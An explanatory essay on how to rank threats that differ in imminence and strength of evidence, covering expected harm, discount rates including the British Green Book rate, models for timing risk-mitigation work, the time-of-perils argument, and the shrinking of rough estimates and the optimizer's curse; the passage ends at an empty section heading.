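# How risk portfolios are ranked when threats differ in imminence and evidence

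## What a risk ranking is, and why timing and evidence complicate it

A risk ranking orders threats by how much they matter, so that organizations with limited money, staff or attention can decide where to act first. Governments rank possible national emergencies, foundations rank the causes they might fund, and researchers rank dangers too, if only by choosing what to study. Ranking is fairly easy when all the threats are of one kind. For example, a highways department can compare road junctions by counting crashes. It is harder when the same list includes river floods, which come every few years and leave records, and a pandemic from an engineered virus, which has never happened and might happen next year, in fifty years or never. The ranker then has to decide how much a threat's position should depend on how soon it might happen and how strong the evidence for it is.

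### Risk and expected harm

Official definitions of risk usually have two parts. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Risk Basis* page defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, as determined by its likelihood and its consequences. Engineers often multiply the two. If *p* is the chance of an event in a given year and *d* is the damage it would do, the expected harm is *p × d*. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, written for engineering students, gives the unit as damage per year. If damage is counted in deaths, the product is the average number of deaths per year over a very long period.

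Two invented threats show how timing and evidence complicate a ranking. Threat A has a 10% chance each year of killing 1,000 people, so its expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Statisticians know the chance and the death toll well because the threat has struck many times. Threat B cannot occur for ten years. Experts guess that it will then have a 0.01% chance each year of killing 10 million people, though they would not be surprised by anything from 0.0001% to 0.1%. The central guess gives 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the ends of the range give 10 and 10,000.

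| Threat | Yearly chance | Expected deaths per year, once possible | Expected deaths, next 5 years | Expected deaths, next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | 500 | 3,000 |
| B, lowest guess | 0.0001% | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| B, central guess | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| B, highest guess | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

The order of A and B depends on B's chance of happening, which nobody has measured. Year for year, B outranks A if that chance is above 0.001%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the lowest guess and a tenth of the central one. Two competent experts can therefore rank the pair in opposite ways without making an arithmetic mistake. The ranking also depends on the period considered. If we count from today and use the central guess, B's expected toll catches up with A's after just over eleven years. A planner who looks only five years ahead gets an expected toll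 of zero for B, whatever the experts guess.

Expected harm also hides the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of risk analysis, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) called the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it treats the two as the same whenever their products match. They preferred to define risk as the full set of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. At the central guess, threat B has about a 0.2% chance of killing anybody in the next thirty years. It will almost certainly kill either nobody or ten million people, so its 20,000 expected deaths don't match any likely outcome. Threat A, by contrast, has roughly a 65% chance of striking at least once in the next ten years. In the risk entry of the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*,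 Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) list expected yearly deaths as one measure among several and warn that none of them is risk itself.

A ranking puts threats in order, while a risk portfolio is the set of threats a body works on and the share of effort each receives. The top-ranked threat need not get the largest share. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US government by the research organisation RAND, found no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, so a high rank for supervolcanoes would be a poor guide to how much to spend on prevention.

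### Present and speculative threats

Threat A is present, meaning that it already causes harm or recurs often enough to be measured. Threat B is speculative, meaning that it has not yet occurred in the form feared, so estimates of its likelihood rest on argument, models or judgement. "Speculative" describes the kind of support an estimate has, not whether the danger is real. A single entry on a list can include both kinds of threat. For pandemics, Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural ones will become more frequent, but little evidence for judging the risk of one from a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen.

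Many of the speculative threats in dispute are also very large, and U.S. law defines two terms for threats of this size. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Some writers use "existential" more widely, to include any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Neither term implies that a threat is speculative. For example, craters show that large asteroids have struck the Earth before.

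### Distant, improbable and poorly evidenced

Someone who calls a threat "remote" may mean that it is far in the future, that it is unlikely, or that nobody has good evidence about it. A threat can have any one of these properties without the others.

| When it could strike | Likelihood | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | High | Good | Flooding on a river with a long record of floods |
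| Soon | High | Poor | More cases in a cluster of illness whose cause doctors have not found |
| Soon | Low | Good | A volcanic supereruption, about 1 in 15,000 in any year |
| Soon | Low | Poor | A pandemic from an engineered pathogen |
| Later | High | Good | Global warming of 2°C |
| Later | High | Poor | Failure of a new building material that nobody has yet watched age |
| Later | Low | Good | A strike in a later century by an asteroid that astronomers already track |
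| Later | Low | Poor | Global warming of more than 4°C |

The figures for supereruptions and warming come from Willis and colleagues, who put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at under 1% and stress how little anyone knows about tipping points in the Earth system. The evidence has gaps even for well-documented risks. The geological record shows that supereruptions happen, but it is incomplete and of little help in predicting when and where the next one will occur.

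The likelihood ratings in the rows with poor evidence are guesses. People commonly rate the likelihood of an engineered pandemic in any single year as "low", but someone with other assumptions could rate it "high". Nuclear war is even harder to rate. Willis and colleagues report estimates of its probability during this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. They give no figure for catastrophe caused by AI, calling its likelihood deeply uncertain and dependent on human decisions.

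Several professions have rules meant to keep judgements of likelihood separate from judgements of evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, gives its authors a scale for each. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. Confidence, rated from "very low" to "very high", reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Authors who do not know how likely something is may not write "about as likely as not", because that phrase means a probability of 33 to 66%, not a lack of knowledge. American intelligence agencies work under a similar rule. *ICD 203*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, asks analysts to state how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they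 are in the basis for that judgement. According to research from the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version did not define levels of confidence, and analysts and agencies were inconsistent in how they distinguished confidence from likelihood.

Low confidence alone is therefore no reason to rank a threat near the bottom. Willis and colleagues point out in a footnote that a low probability of one outcome implies a high probability of its opposite, but low confidence in one outcome does not imply high confidence in its opposite. Low confidence means that the estimate could easily change. The estimate for threat B could rise by a factor of ten or fall by a factor of a hundred.

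Specialists disagree about whether to rely on probabilities when data are scarce. Kaplan and Garrick held that probability is meant for exactly this situation, since it expresses a state of knowledge and doesn't require a long run of repeated events. Willis and colleagues declined to make probabilities the main basis for comparing their six threats. They judged that the evidence was too sparse, and the processes too different, for a numerical comparison to reveal more than it hid. Their caution suits a document meant to inform, but it is harder to maintain when dividing a fixed budget, because any division implicitly compares the threats.

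### Imminence discounting and evidence asymmetry

Imminence is how soon a threat could first cause serious harm. Imminence discounting means giving a threat less weight the later it could arrive, and several quite different practices have this effect. Economists apply a discount rate, which at 3% a year would reduce the weight of a harm ten years away by about a quarter. Planners set a cut-off date and give no weight to anything after it. An earlier rule for Britain's national assessment, in a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), limited it to risks with a credible possibility of occurring within two years. That rule would exclude Threat B however probable it was, but the thirty-year horizon that the US Congress set for the assessment by Willis and colleagues would include it. Other threats go onto a separate list, as in the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025),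 which covers 26 medium- to long-term risks. People also often put off distant problems out of habit.

The reasons behind these practices also differ. The current British register looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts because, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), malicious threats can change much more quickly. This reason concerns how far ahead anyone can forecast. It does not imply that a death in year six matters less than a death in year one, although some discount rates do imply this. Similarly, putting risks on a separate list does not necessarily give them less weight, which depends on the money and staff assigned to the list.

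The other complication is uneven evidence. Recurring threats produce data that unprecedented ones lack, so a single standard of proof treats them unequally. Suppose that B has become possible and a hundred years then pass without an event. The chance of such a quiet century is 99% under the central guess, about 90% under the highest, and almost 100% under the lowest, so observing one would barely help anyone choose between guesses that differ by a factor of a thousand. Threat A strikes about ten times in a century, so a few decades of records would expose a badly wrong estimate.

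This label, too, covers several practices. Some bodies require a record of past events before they will list a threat. Others list it but move a weakly supported estimate towards a more ordinary value, as Bayesian statisticians do. Others leave the number blank, which can easily be counted as zero when somebody adds up the column. Others put the burden of proof on whoever raises the alarm. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues against this last practice on the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Heather Douglas, between two institutions that set their standard of proof by how much harm a mistake would do. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid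 convicting the innocent.

Price was answering a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which called for discussion of AI to turn from a hypothetical doomsday to the harms AI was already causing. His principle explains why a speculative threat may deserve consideration even when the evidence is weak, but not how much of a budget it should get. Price concedes that, taken far enough, the principle would forbid almost anything that someone claimed could cause a large enough disaster.

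### When a ranking counts as a mistake

Misallocation here means effort that differed from what the evidence available at the time justified, so a disaster alone does not show that somebody should have ranked the risk higher. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. If asked whether reaching in was risky, he would have said no, and given what he knew he would have been right, although people who knew about the snake would have answered differently. If he had heard a rattle and reached in anyway, he would have made a mistake even if the snake had not bitten him.

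Price recounts the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The decision to launch was bad given the warnings managers already had, and it would have been just as bad if the crew had returned safely. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

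Some popular inferences fail the same test. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, argues that experts and the public attend too much to familiar hazards, and points out that most scientists and policymakers paid little attention to pandemics for a long period before Covid-19. The pandemic alone does not establish misallocation. One would also have to show that what people knew or could readily have found out before 2020 called for more effort than they made. If a foundation spends thirty years on threat B and nothing happens, that does not establish misallocation either, because the central guess gave that outcome a probability of 99.8%.

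### Who ranks, and what they have to decide

The decision being made also affects what the evidence justifies. Governments rank threats mainly to make emergency plans, which cover what to stockpile, which services to train and which scenarios to rehearse. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), for example, is written for people who work on risk and resilience, including businesses and voluntary groups. These planners need threats described concretely enough to prepare for, and they have good reason to start with A, which will probably strike within the decade.

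Foundations deciding on grants have no duty to cover every danger, so they can leave A to the government and back work on B if they find the guess credible and see a useful way to spend the money. They care about how much an extra grant would change, so a large threat that already has plenty of funders may rank below a smaller one that has none.

For researchers deciding where to direct their own and their students' effort, poor evidence can be a reason to study a threat. Another study of A would make its estimate slightly more precise. A study showing that B's yearly chance is below 0.001% would reverse the order of the two threats, and one showing that it is near 0.1% would make B a hundred times as important as A. Willis and colleagues divide the work in much this way, recommending plans and strategies for risks with adequate evidence and a federally funded research programme to reduce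 uncertainty about the rest.

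## How much the nearness of a threat should count in theory

If two threats have the same likelihood, death toll and quality of evidence, but one could strike this year and the other only in ten years, there are five main reasons for putting the nearer one first. Some people hold that a harm matters less the later it comes, a view economists call pure time preference. People may be richer in ten years, in which case a given loss will hurt them less. Something else may happen first and make the later threat irrelevant. People usually know more about what will help against a close threat. Finally, only people working now can do anything about the nearer threat, while people in the future can also work on the later one.

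Economists base a discount rate on time preference, wealth and the chance of an interruption. The rate leaves out how useful work done today would be, which depends on what people know and who else will help.

### What goes into a discount rate

Economists discount a future harm by dividing it by (1 + *r*) once for each year until it occurs, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. The British government's main rate was 3.5% until October 2026. Threat B cannot occur for ten years, so at that rate the 1,000 deaths expected in its first year (at the central guess) count as about 709. Under a five-year cut-off, they count as zero.

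At 709 deaths a year, B still outweighs threat A's 100 by seven to one, and the two would be level only at a discount rate of about 26%. Discounting raises the yearly chance at which B overtakes A from one in 100,000 to about one in 71,000, but the experts' guesses about B's yearly chance differ by a factor of a thousand. So over a ten-year delay, an ordinary discount rate will seldom decide a ranking, while a cut-off always will. Discounting matters more over longer delays. At 3.5%, a harm thirty years away keeps only 36% of its weight.

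HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued in February of that year, builds the 3.5% from this formula:

*r* = *δ* + *L* + *μg*

Here *δ* is pure time preference, *L* is an allowance for catastrophe, *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and *μ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The Treasury set *μ* at 1 and *g* at 2%, so the wealth effect is 2%.

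| Component | Yearly rate | Weight of 1,000 deaths ten years away, if this were the only component |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (*δ*) | 0.5% | 951 |
| Catastrophe allowance (*L*) | 1.0% | 905 |
| Wealth effect (*μg*) | 2.0% | 820 |
| All three | 3.5% | 709 |

Most of the discount comes from the wealth effect, which has little to do with deaths. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about 22% richer in ten years, so an extra pound will do less for them, but an extra year of life will do them as much good as it does now. HM Treasury therefore told officials to leave out the wealth effect when counting effects on life and health, and to use a rate of 1.5%. At that rate B's 1,000 deaths count as 862, while the rate that gives 709 is better suited to damage to buildings.

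The catastrophe allowance is harder to interpret. HM Treasury describes it as covering unpredictable events, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project, plus a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with incomes. It is too large to be the chance that everything comes to an end. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 63% over a century, whereas even the pessimistic estimate of the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, or roughly 0.18% a year. The allowance is also awkward for ranking threats, because when disaster seems more likely, the discount rate rises and projects that would protect people in a later disaster count for less.

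### The change to the British rate in October 2026

On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury updated the discounting guidance in *The Green Book* (2013), the manual British officials follow when they appraise public spending. According to the University of York (2026), whose economist Mark Freeman co-led the review behind the change, the headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, and the Treasury will now review it every five years. At 3%, B's 1,000 deaths count as about 744.

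Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended a risk-free rate of 2% plus 1% for risk. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, because they judged the old figure out of date, and raised *μ* to 1.25. They also subtracted half a percentage point for rare disasters, because a society that might become much poorer has reason to save. The result was 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and practice abroad.

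They kept the 1% allowance but justified it differently, as a charge on projects that pay off mainly when the country is prospering. They argued that projects that pay off when things go badly should be treated the opposite way, so they proposed a rate of 1.5% for programmes such as pandemic preparedness, subject to the Treasury's consent in each case. This removes the awkwardness in the old allowance, because the prospect of disaster now counts in favour of preparing for one.

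For deaths the effect could be larger still. Freeman and Groom would end the separate rate for health and convert health effects into money, at a value that rises with incomes. They consider growth of about 2% a year an acceptable default. On that assumption, B's 1,000 deaths would count as about 907 at the standard 3%. At the rate for pandemic preparedness they would count as about 1,050, so the delay would give B slightly more weight. These are among the reviewers' 23 proposals, of which the Treasury accepted 15 in full and five in part.

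### Whether a later death matters less in itself

Pure time preference is the only component that treats a later harm as less bad just because it is later. Many philosophers, including John Broome and Stephen Gardiner, reject it because they see no reason why the date of a death should change how much it matters. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, urged the Treasury to set this component at zero, calling any higher value "difficult to justify morally". HM Treasury's February guidance partly adopted this approach, asking officials to repeat their calculations without pure time preference for projects lasting more than fifty years and to report the difference. It cited the Stern Review of 2006, which had found it ethically indefensible to apply such a preference to large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present.

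Freeman and Groom kept the 0.5%, though they conceded that there is little good evidence about what society prefers. They recommended dropping the second set of calculations and showing ministers the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, to allow open debate about fairness between generations. There is also a democratic argument for a positive rate, since a government that spends its citizens' money has some reason to respect their impatience, even though the fact that they are impatient doesn't show that they are right to be.

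A few philosophers defend the preference itself. Harry Lloyd (2021) argues that closeness in time strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives, much as family ties strengthen duties between relatives. Andreas Mogensen (2022) considers a related case, in which each generation may favour the generations nearest to it as parents may favour their children. The kinship analogy is of little help with threats A and B, because most of the people B could kill in ten years are alive now and are the same people A endangers. It is more relevant to harms centuries away, where the size of the preference also starts to matter. At 0.5% a year, a death ten years from now counts about 5% less than a death today, but one death today outweighs about 147 deaths a thousand years from now.

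### When to work on a threat

Someone who counts every death equally, whenever it occurs, may still have good reason to work on near threats first because of what that work would achieve.

Ord addresses part of this question in an article on when to do different kinds of work on existential risk. Early work on the details of a distant threat suffers from nearsightedness, because people don't yet know what form the threat will take and much of what they do may turn out to be irrelevant. Ord's considerations mostly favour using the early years to set a direction and recruit people, and leaving direct work on the problem until later. If a field doubles in size in its first decade, it will have twice as many people at work when they know what to do. On this view, a distant threat can deserve money now, but more for recruitment and planning than for solutions.

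That advice assumes there will be time to act later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considered threats whose timing is unknown. For example, he compared safety work for a scenario in which roughly human-level AI arrived within twenty years with work for one in which it arrived in twenty to seventy years. Almost everyone he knew of thought the later scenario was much more likely. He argued that work on the early scenario might still be worth more, because few people would have had time to do any before the AI arrived.

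The argument depends on diminishing returns. When nobody knows whether a problem will take ten years of work or a million, each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Suppose a problem could take anywhere from one researcher-year to a million, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 then adds one-sixth to the chance of success, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000. So one extra researcher-year adds ten times as much to the chance of solving a problem that will receive 100 in total as it does for one that will receive 1,000.

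### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In the simpler of his models, work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. The value of extra work on the early scenario, divided by the value of extra work on the late one, is then the product of three ratios: how probable the early scenario is compared with the late one, how relevant present work is to each, and how much total effort the late scenario will receive compared with the early one. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians gave

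0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Extra work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable, although that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

His other model allows for growth. Here work attracts more work, and the total on each problem grows exponentially until somebody needs the solution. Anyone who raises the total by 1% today also leaves it 1% higher at the deadline, whenever that falls. Under the same diminishing returns, a 1% boost adds the same amount to the chance of success in either scenario, so having little time left no longer makes the early work more valuable. What counts instead is how easy a 1% boost is, which depends on how much work people have already done. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much, which gave

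0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On these figures work on the late scenario is worth about half as much again as work on the early one.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the time of need, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

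A handful of people at one institute supplied all these estimates, and only the probabilities were estimated after a discussion. Combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 in the simpler model and 0.17 in the growth model, while combining the highest gives 153 and 17. Either model can therefore favour either scenario, depending on whose guesses are used. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged the spread and was reluctant to take the outputs at face value. He concluded only that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other, and leaned slightly towards more effort on the early scenario.

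He built the models to err in opposite directions. One assumes that work today attracts no later work, and the other assumes that the field grows exponentially for seventy years without levelling off. Both assumptions are equally implausible. The assumption about diminishing returns matters just as much. If each year of work were equally useful regardless of how many came before it, total effort would drop out of the simpler model and the answer would be 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33, in favour of the late scenario. If the chance of success grew with the square root of effort, the same medians would give 1.04, almost a tie.

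The reasoning favours only those near threats that would arrive before many people had worked on them. A flood-prone river is a present threat, but engineers have worked on floods for centuries and know roughly what protection costs. Cotton-Barratt restricted his model to problems whose difficulty is almost unknown and advised modelling the difficulty directly when it is better understood. For threat A, that would mean estimating how many deaths the next million pounds would prevent.

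He also gave a reason to expect too little work on early scenarios. Suppose a threat has a 1% chance of arriving within twenty years. In 99 cases out of 100, people who spent those years preparing for it will appear to have wasted them, and in hindsight the chance may seem to have been nearly zero. Few people want to risk that. The work would still have been reasonable if 1% was a fair estimate at the time, but a researcher choosing a career may care more about how it will look. On the other hand, if many people prepare conspicuously for an early arrival that doesn't come, the public may stop listening when the later, more likely date approaches.

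### Whether a dangerous century makes survival worth more

Many writers who urge work on existential risk believe both that the risk this century is high and that reducing it would be enormously valuable, because so many future lives depend on it. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the first belief weakens the case for the second, although the two seem to support each other.

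In his simple model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of life. If the risk is 2%, it is worth 49.

Now suppose somebody halves the risk in this century only. If the risk was 20%, the chance of surviving the century rises by ten percentage points. A world that survives has an expected value of five centuries, counting the present one, so the gain is 10% of five, or half a century. If the risk was 2%, the chance of survival rises by only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is still half a century. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*, whatever the initial risk, so even removing the risk altogether is worth only one century of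 life.

If one measures the reduction in percentage points instead, the same reduction is worth less when the starting risk is higher. Going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% is worth ten times as much.

Both results depend on counting future generations. Greater danger raises the number of lives that can be saved now but lowers the number expected in the future, and in the simple model the two effects cancel. For someone who cares only about people alive today, only the first effect matters, so halving a 20% risk of extinction would save ten times as many of them, in expectation, as halving a 2% risk. Thorstad allows that some measures may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, but he disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

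The simple model makes strict assumptions, and he tests ways of relaxing them. If the value of a century grows as the square of the number of centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times as much when it is 20%. If all centuries are equally valuable and somebody could cut the risk by 10% in every one of them, starting from 20%, the gain would be only five-ninths of a century's value.

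### The time of perils

The best reply, as Thorstad agrees, is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a time of perils after they gain the power to destroy themselves and before they learn to control it. Those that survive become much safer. If that is right, surviving this century could secure a very long future. In the table, the risk is 20% a century for as long as the perils last, and the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% is given in centuries of human life.

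| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the perils never end, the same cut is worth 0.1. The cut is therefore worth a lot only if the perils are short and the safety afterwards is very great. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of dying for one weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

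He finds the arguments for a short time of perils weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains why this should happen soon or reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, while most people who think the risk is high worry about new technology. Technology meant for safety can be dangerous too. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with a total risk of one in six.

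Thorstad sets aside the argument, important to his opponents, that advanced AI might itself end the perils, for instance by bringing civilisation under a single body able to manage the other risks. Even if the arguments for a short time of perils are weak, the perils could still be short. A reader who gave a 10% chance to the most optimistic scenario in the table, two centuries of danger and then a risk of 0.01%, would get 16 centuries of expected value from that possibility alone. To reject the case for astronomical value, one must be fairly confident that the danger will last, or be unwilling to let small chances of enormous gains decide the question.

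The same reasoning can justify discounting the far future without pure time preference. If humanity may not survive to enjoy a benefit, the benefit is worth less now, even to someone who is impartial between dates. A constant extinction risk of 20% a century works like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. Over the ten-year delay, this would reduce the weight of B's 1,000 deaths only to that of 978, but it would remove nearly nine-tenths of the weight of anything a thousand years away.

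## How much weak evidence should count in theory

Ordinary discount rates make little difference to a threat ten years away, so threat B's place in the ranking depends mostly on how much a planner should trust the experts' widely differing guesses about how likely it is.

### Why the evidence is uneven

The difference in evidence between threats starts with how many times each has occurred. When analysts estimate a rate from a count, their typical error is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the count. Threat A has struck about ten times in a century, so they can estimate its yearly chance at 10%, give or take about three percentage points.

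For something that has never happened, statisticians use the "rule of three": after *n* years without an event, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below 3/*n*. Ruling out even the highest guess for B would take 3,000 years without an event. Showing that B's chance is below one in 100,000, the level at which it ties with A, would take 300,000. Human extinction is an extreme case because any record people can consult will contain no examples of it.

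Repeated disasters also show which remedies work. After each flood, engineers can compare towns that had flood walls with towns that didn't, and estimate how much damage the next wall will prevent. Nobody can make that comparison for a defence against an unprecedented pandemic, because in a quiet year a defence that works looks the same as one that doesn't. People who want money for B therefore have to multiply a guess about the danger by a guess about the remedy, while those who want money for A can measure both. Data about causes can sometimes substitute for a record of past disasters. Astronomers, for instance, can count asteroids through telescopes without waiting for one to hit.

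Uneven evidence can distort a ranking in either direction. A funder who pays only for remedies that have passed a trial will give B nothing, however large the threat is. A funder who goes by the best available guess may give it far too much. Suppose thirty speculative threats would each cause 100 deaths a year, and guesses about them are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The highest of the thirty guesses will usually be about a hundred times too high. A threat no worse than the others will then seem to cause 10,000 deaths a year, and the funder will have no record with which to correct the mistake.

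### Karnofsky's case for shrinking rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument against taking such guesses at face value in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a blog post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He was answering donors who estimated the value of a gift by multiplying several rough guesses, and who defended the result by saying it was as likely to be too low as too high.

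He replied that people already know something before they see an estimate, and should combine that knowledge with the estimate. His example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by their reviews. The site gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the average score of 3.66 stars. A beer with three real reviews, all of five stars, then scores 3.97, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what one would expect before looking at the particular case.

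For quantities that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), there is an exact formula. If the prior has average *m* and spread *s*, and the new estimate is *V* with typical error *e*, the best combined estimate is

(*m*/*s*² + *V*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

When a prior is combined with an estimate, each counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its spread or error. For example, if the prior has an average of 0 and a spread of 1, and the estimate is 10 with a typical error of 1, the two count equally and the combined estimate is 5. If the typical error is 3 instead, the combined estimate is 1.

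Karnofsky then considered an estimate so rough that its error is as large as the estimate itself. Putting *V* = *e* = *X* into the formula, with the same prior, gives

*X* / (*X*² + 1)

An initial estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Above 1, a larger initial estimate produces a smaller final estimate.

The remedy is more evidence of different kinds. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a sequel from later in 2011, Karnofsky calculated that *K* independent estimates of *X* give a combined result of *KX* / (*K* + *X*²). Ten rough estimates of 10 therefore give about 0.9, and a hundred give 5. He warned that estimates for the same project are seldom independent, because analysts tend to share data and assumptions.

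The fall at high values of *X* depends on how error grows with the size of the claim. Ord, commenting on the sequel, doubted that error grows in full proportion and suggested half of *X* or the square root of *X* as alternatives. With half of *X*, the final estimate still falls eventually, but it peaks at 1 instead of 0.5. With the square root, the final estimate becomes *X* / (1 + *X*), which keeps rising but stays below 1.

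The formula can handle guesses that differ by factors of ten if it is applied on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that, before hearing from the experts, a sceptic would have put the yearly chance of something like B at 0.0001%, give or take a factor of ten, and that she considers their central guess of 0.01% equally uncertain. The formula weights the two figures equally and gives 0.001%, the chance at which B ties with A. But 0.001% is only the middle of her new range. The average is higher, because a chance ten times higher would add far more deaths than a chance ten times lower would remove. It comes to about 0.0038%, or roughly 380 deaths a year, which puts B well ahead.

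This gap between the median and the average is a weak point in the case for shrinking. Karnofsky returned to the subject in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), using distributions that allow for extreme values. He worked with medians because the averages came out unrealistically high, though he thought his general conclusions applied to averages too. But comparing expected deaths requires the average, which a small chance of a very high value can dominate.

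### The optimizer's curse

Estimates need shrinking even when nobody has been careless or biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, because choosing the highest favours estimates that happen to be too high. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a typical error of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, and with thirty options it will average about 2.

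When all the estimates are equally reliable, the curse does little harm, because the top option is still the best bet. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the person choosing expects too much from the decision but isn't making a bad one.

That is no longer true when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among thirty projects, whose true effects varied with a spread of 100 lives per million dollars. The typical error was 50 lives for the well-evidenced half of the projects and 200 for the speculative half. An evaluator who took the highest estimate picked a speculative project 93% of the time and was usually wrong. One who ignored the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives. An evaluator who applied the precision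 formula, which multiplies the well-evidenced estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, did best and chose a well-evidenced project in 90% of runs.

The simulation assumes that the true effects of speculative projects vary no more than those of the others, and titotal warns that different assumptions would give different results. This assumption is doubtful for unprecedented threats, because a defence against a global catastrophe might save nobody or millions, a much wider range than for flood walls. In this set-up, if the true effects of speculative projects are more than about one and a half times as spread out as those of the others, the best-looking speculative project is the better choice, even after its estimated effect is shrunk.

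Applying the correction requires knowing how much the true effects vary. An organisation with a long record of predictions and results can work this out. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, objects that no such record exists for novel causes. Causes with less evidence therefore have a less certain prior as well as a less certain estimate. To illustrate how loose an invented probability can be, he guessed the chance that someone will copy a whole human brain into a computer within the analyst's lifetime. He started at 1 in 10,000, moved to 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000.

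GiveWell applies no general correction. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, it told critics that it already mostly deals with the curse by making sceptical adjustments to individual inputs. For example, according to titotal, it multiplies the benefit reported in an influential study of deworming by 0.13. This kind of adjustment requires a trial result to start from.

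### How much depends on the prior

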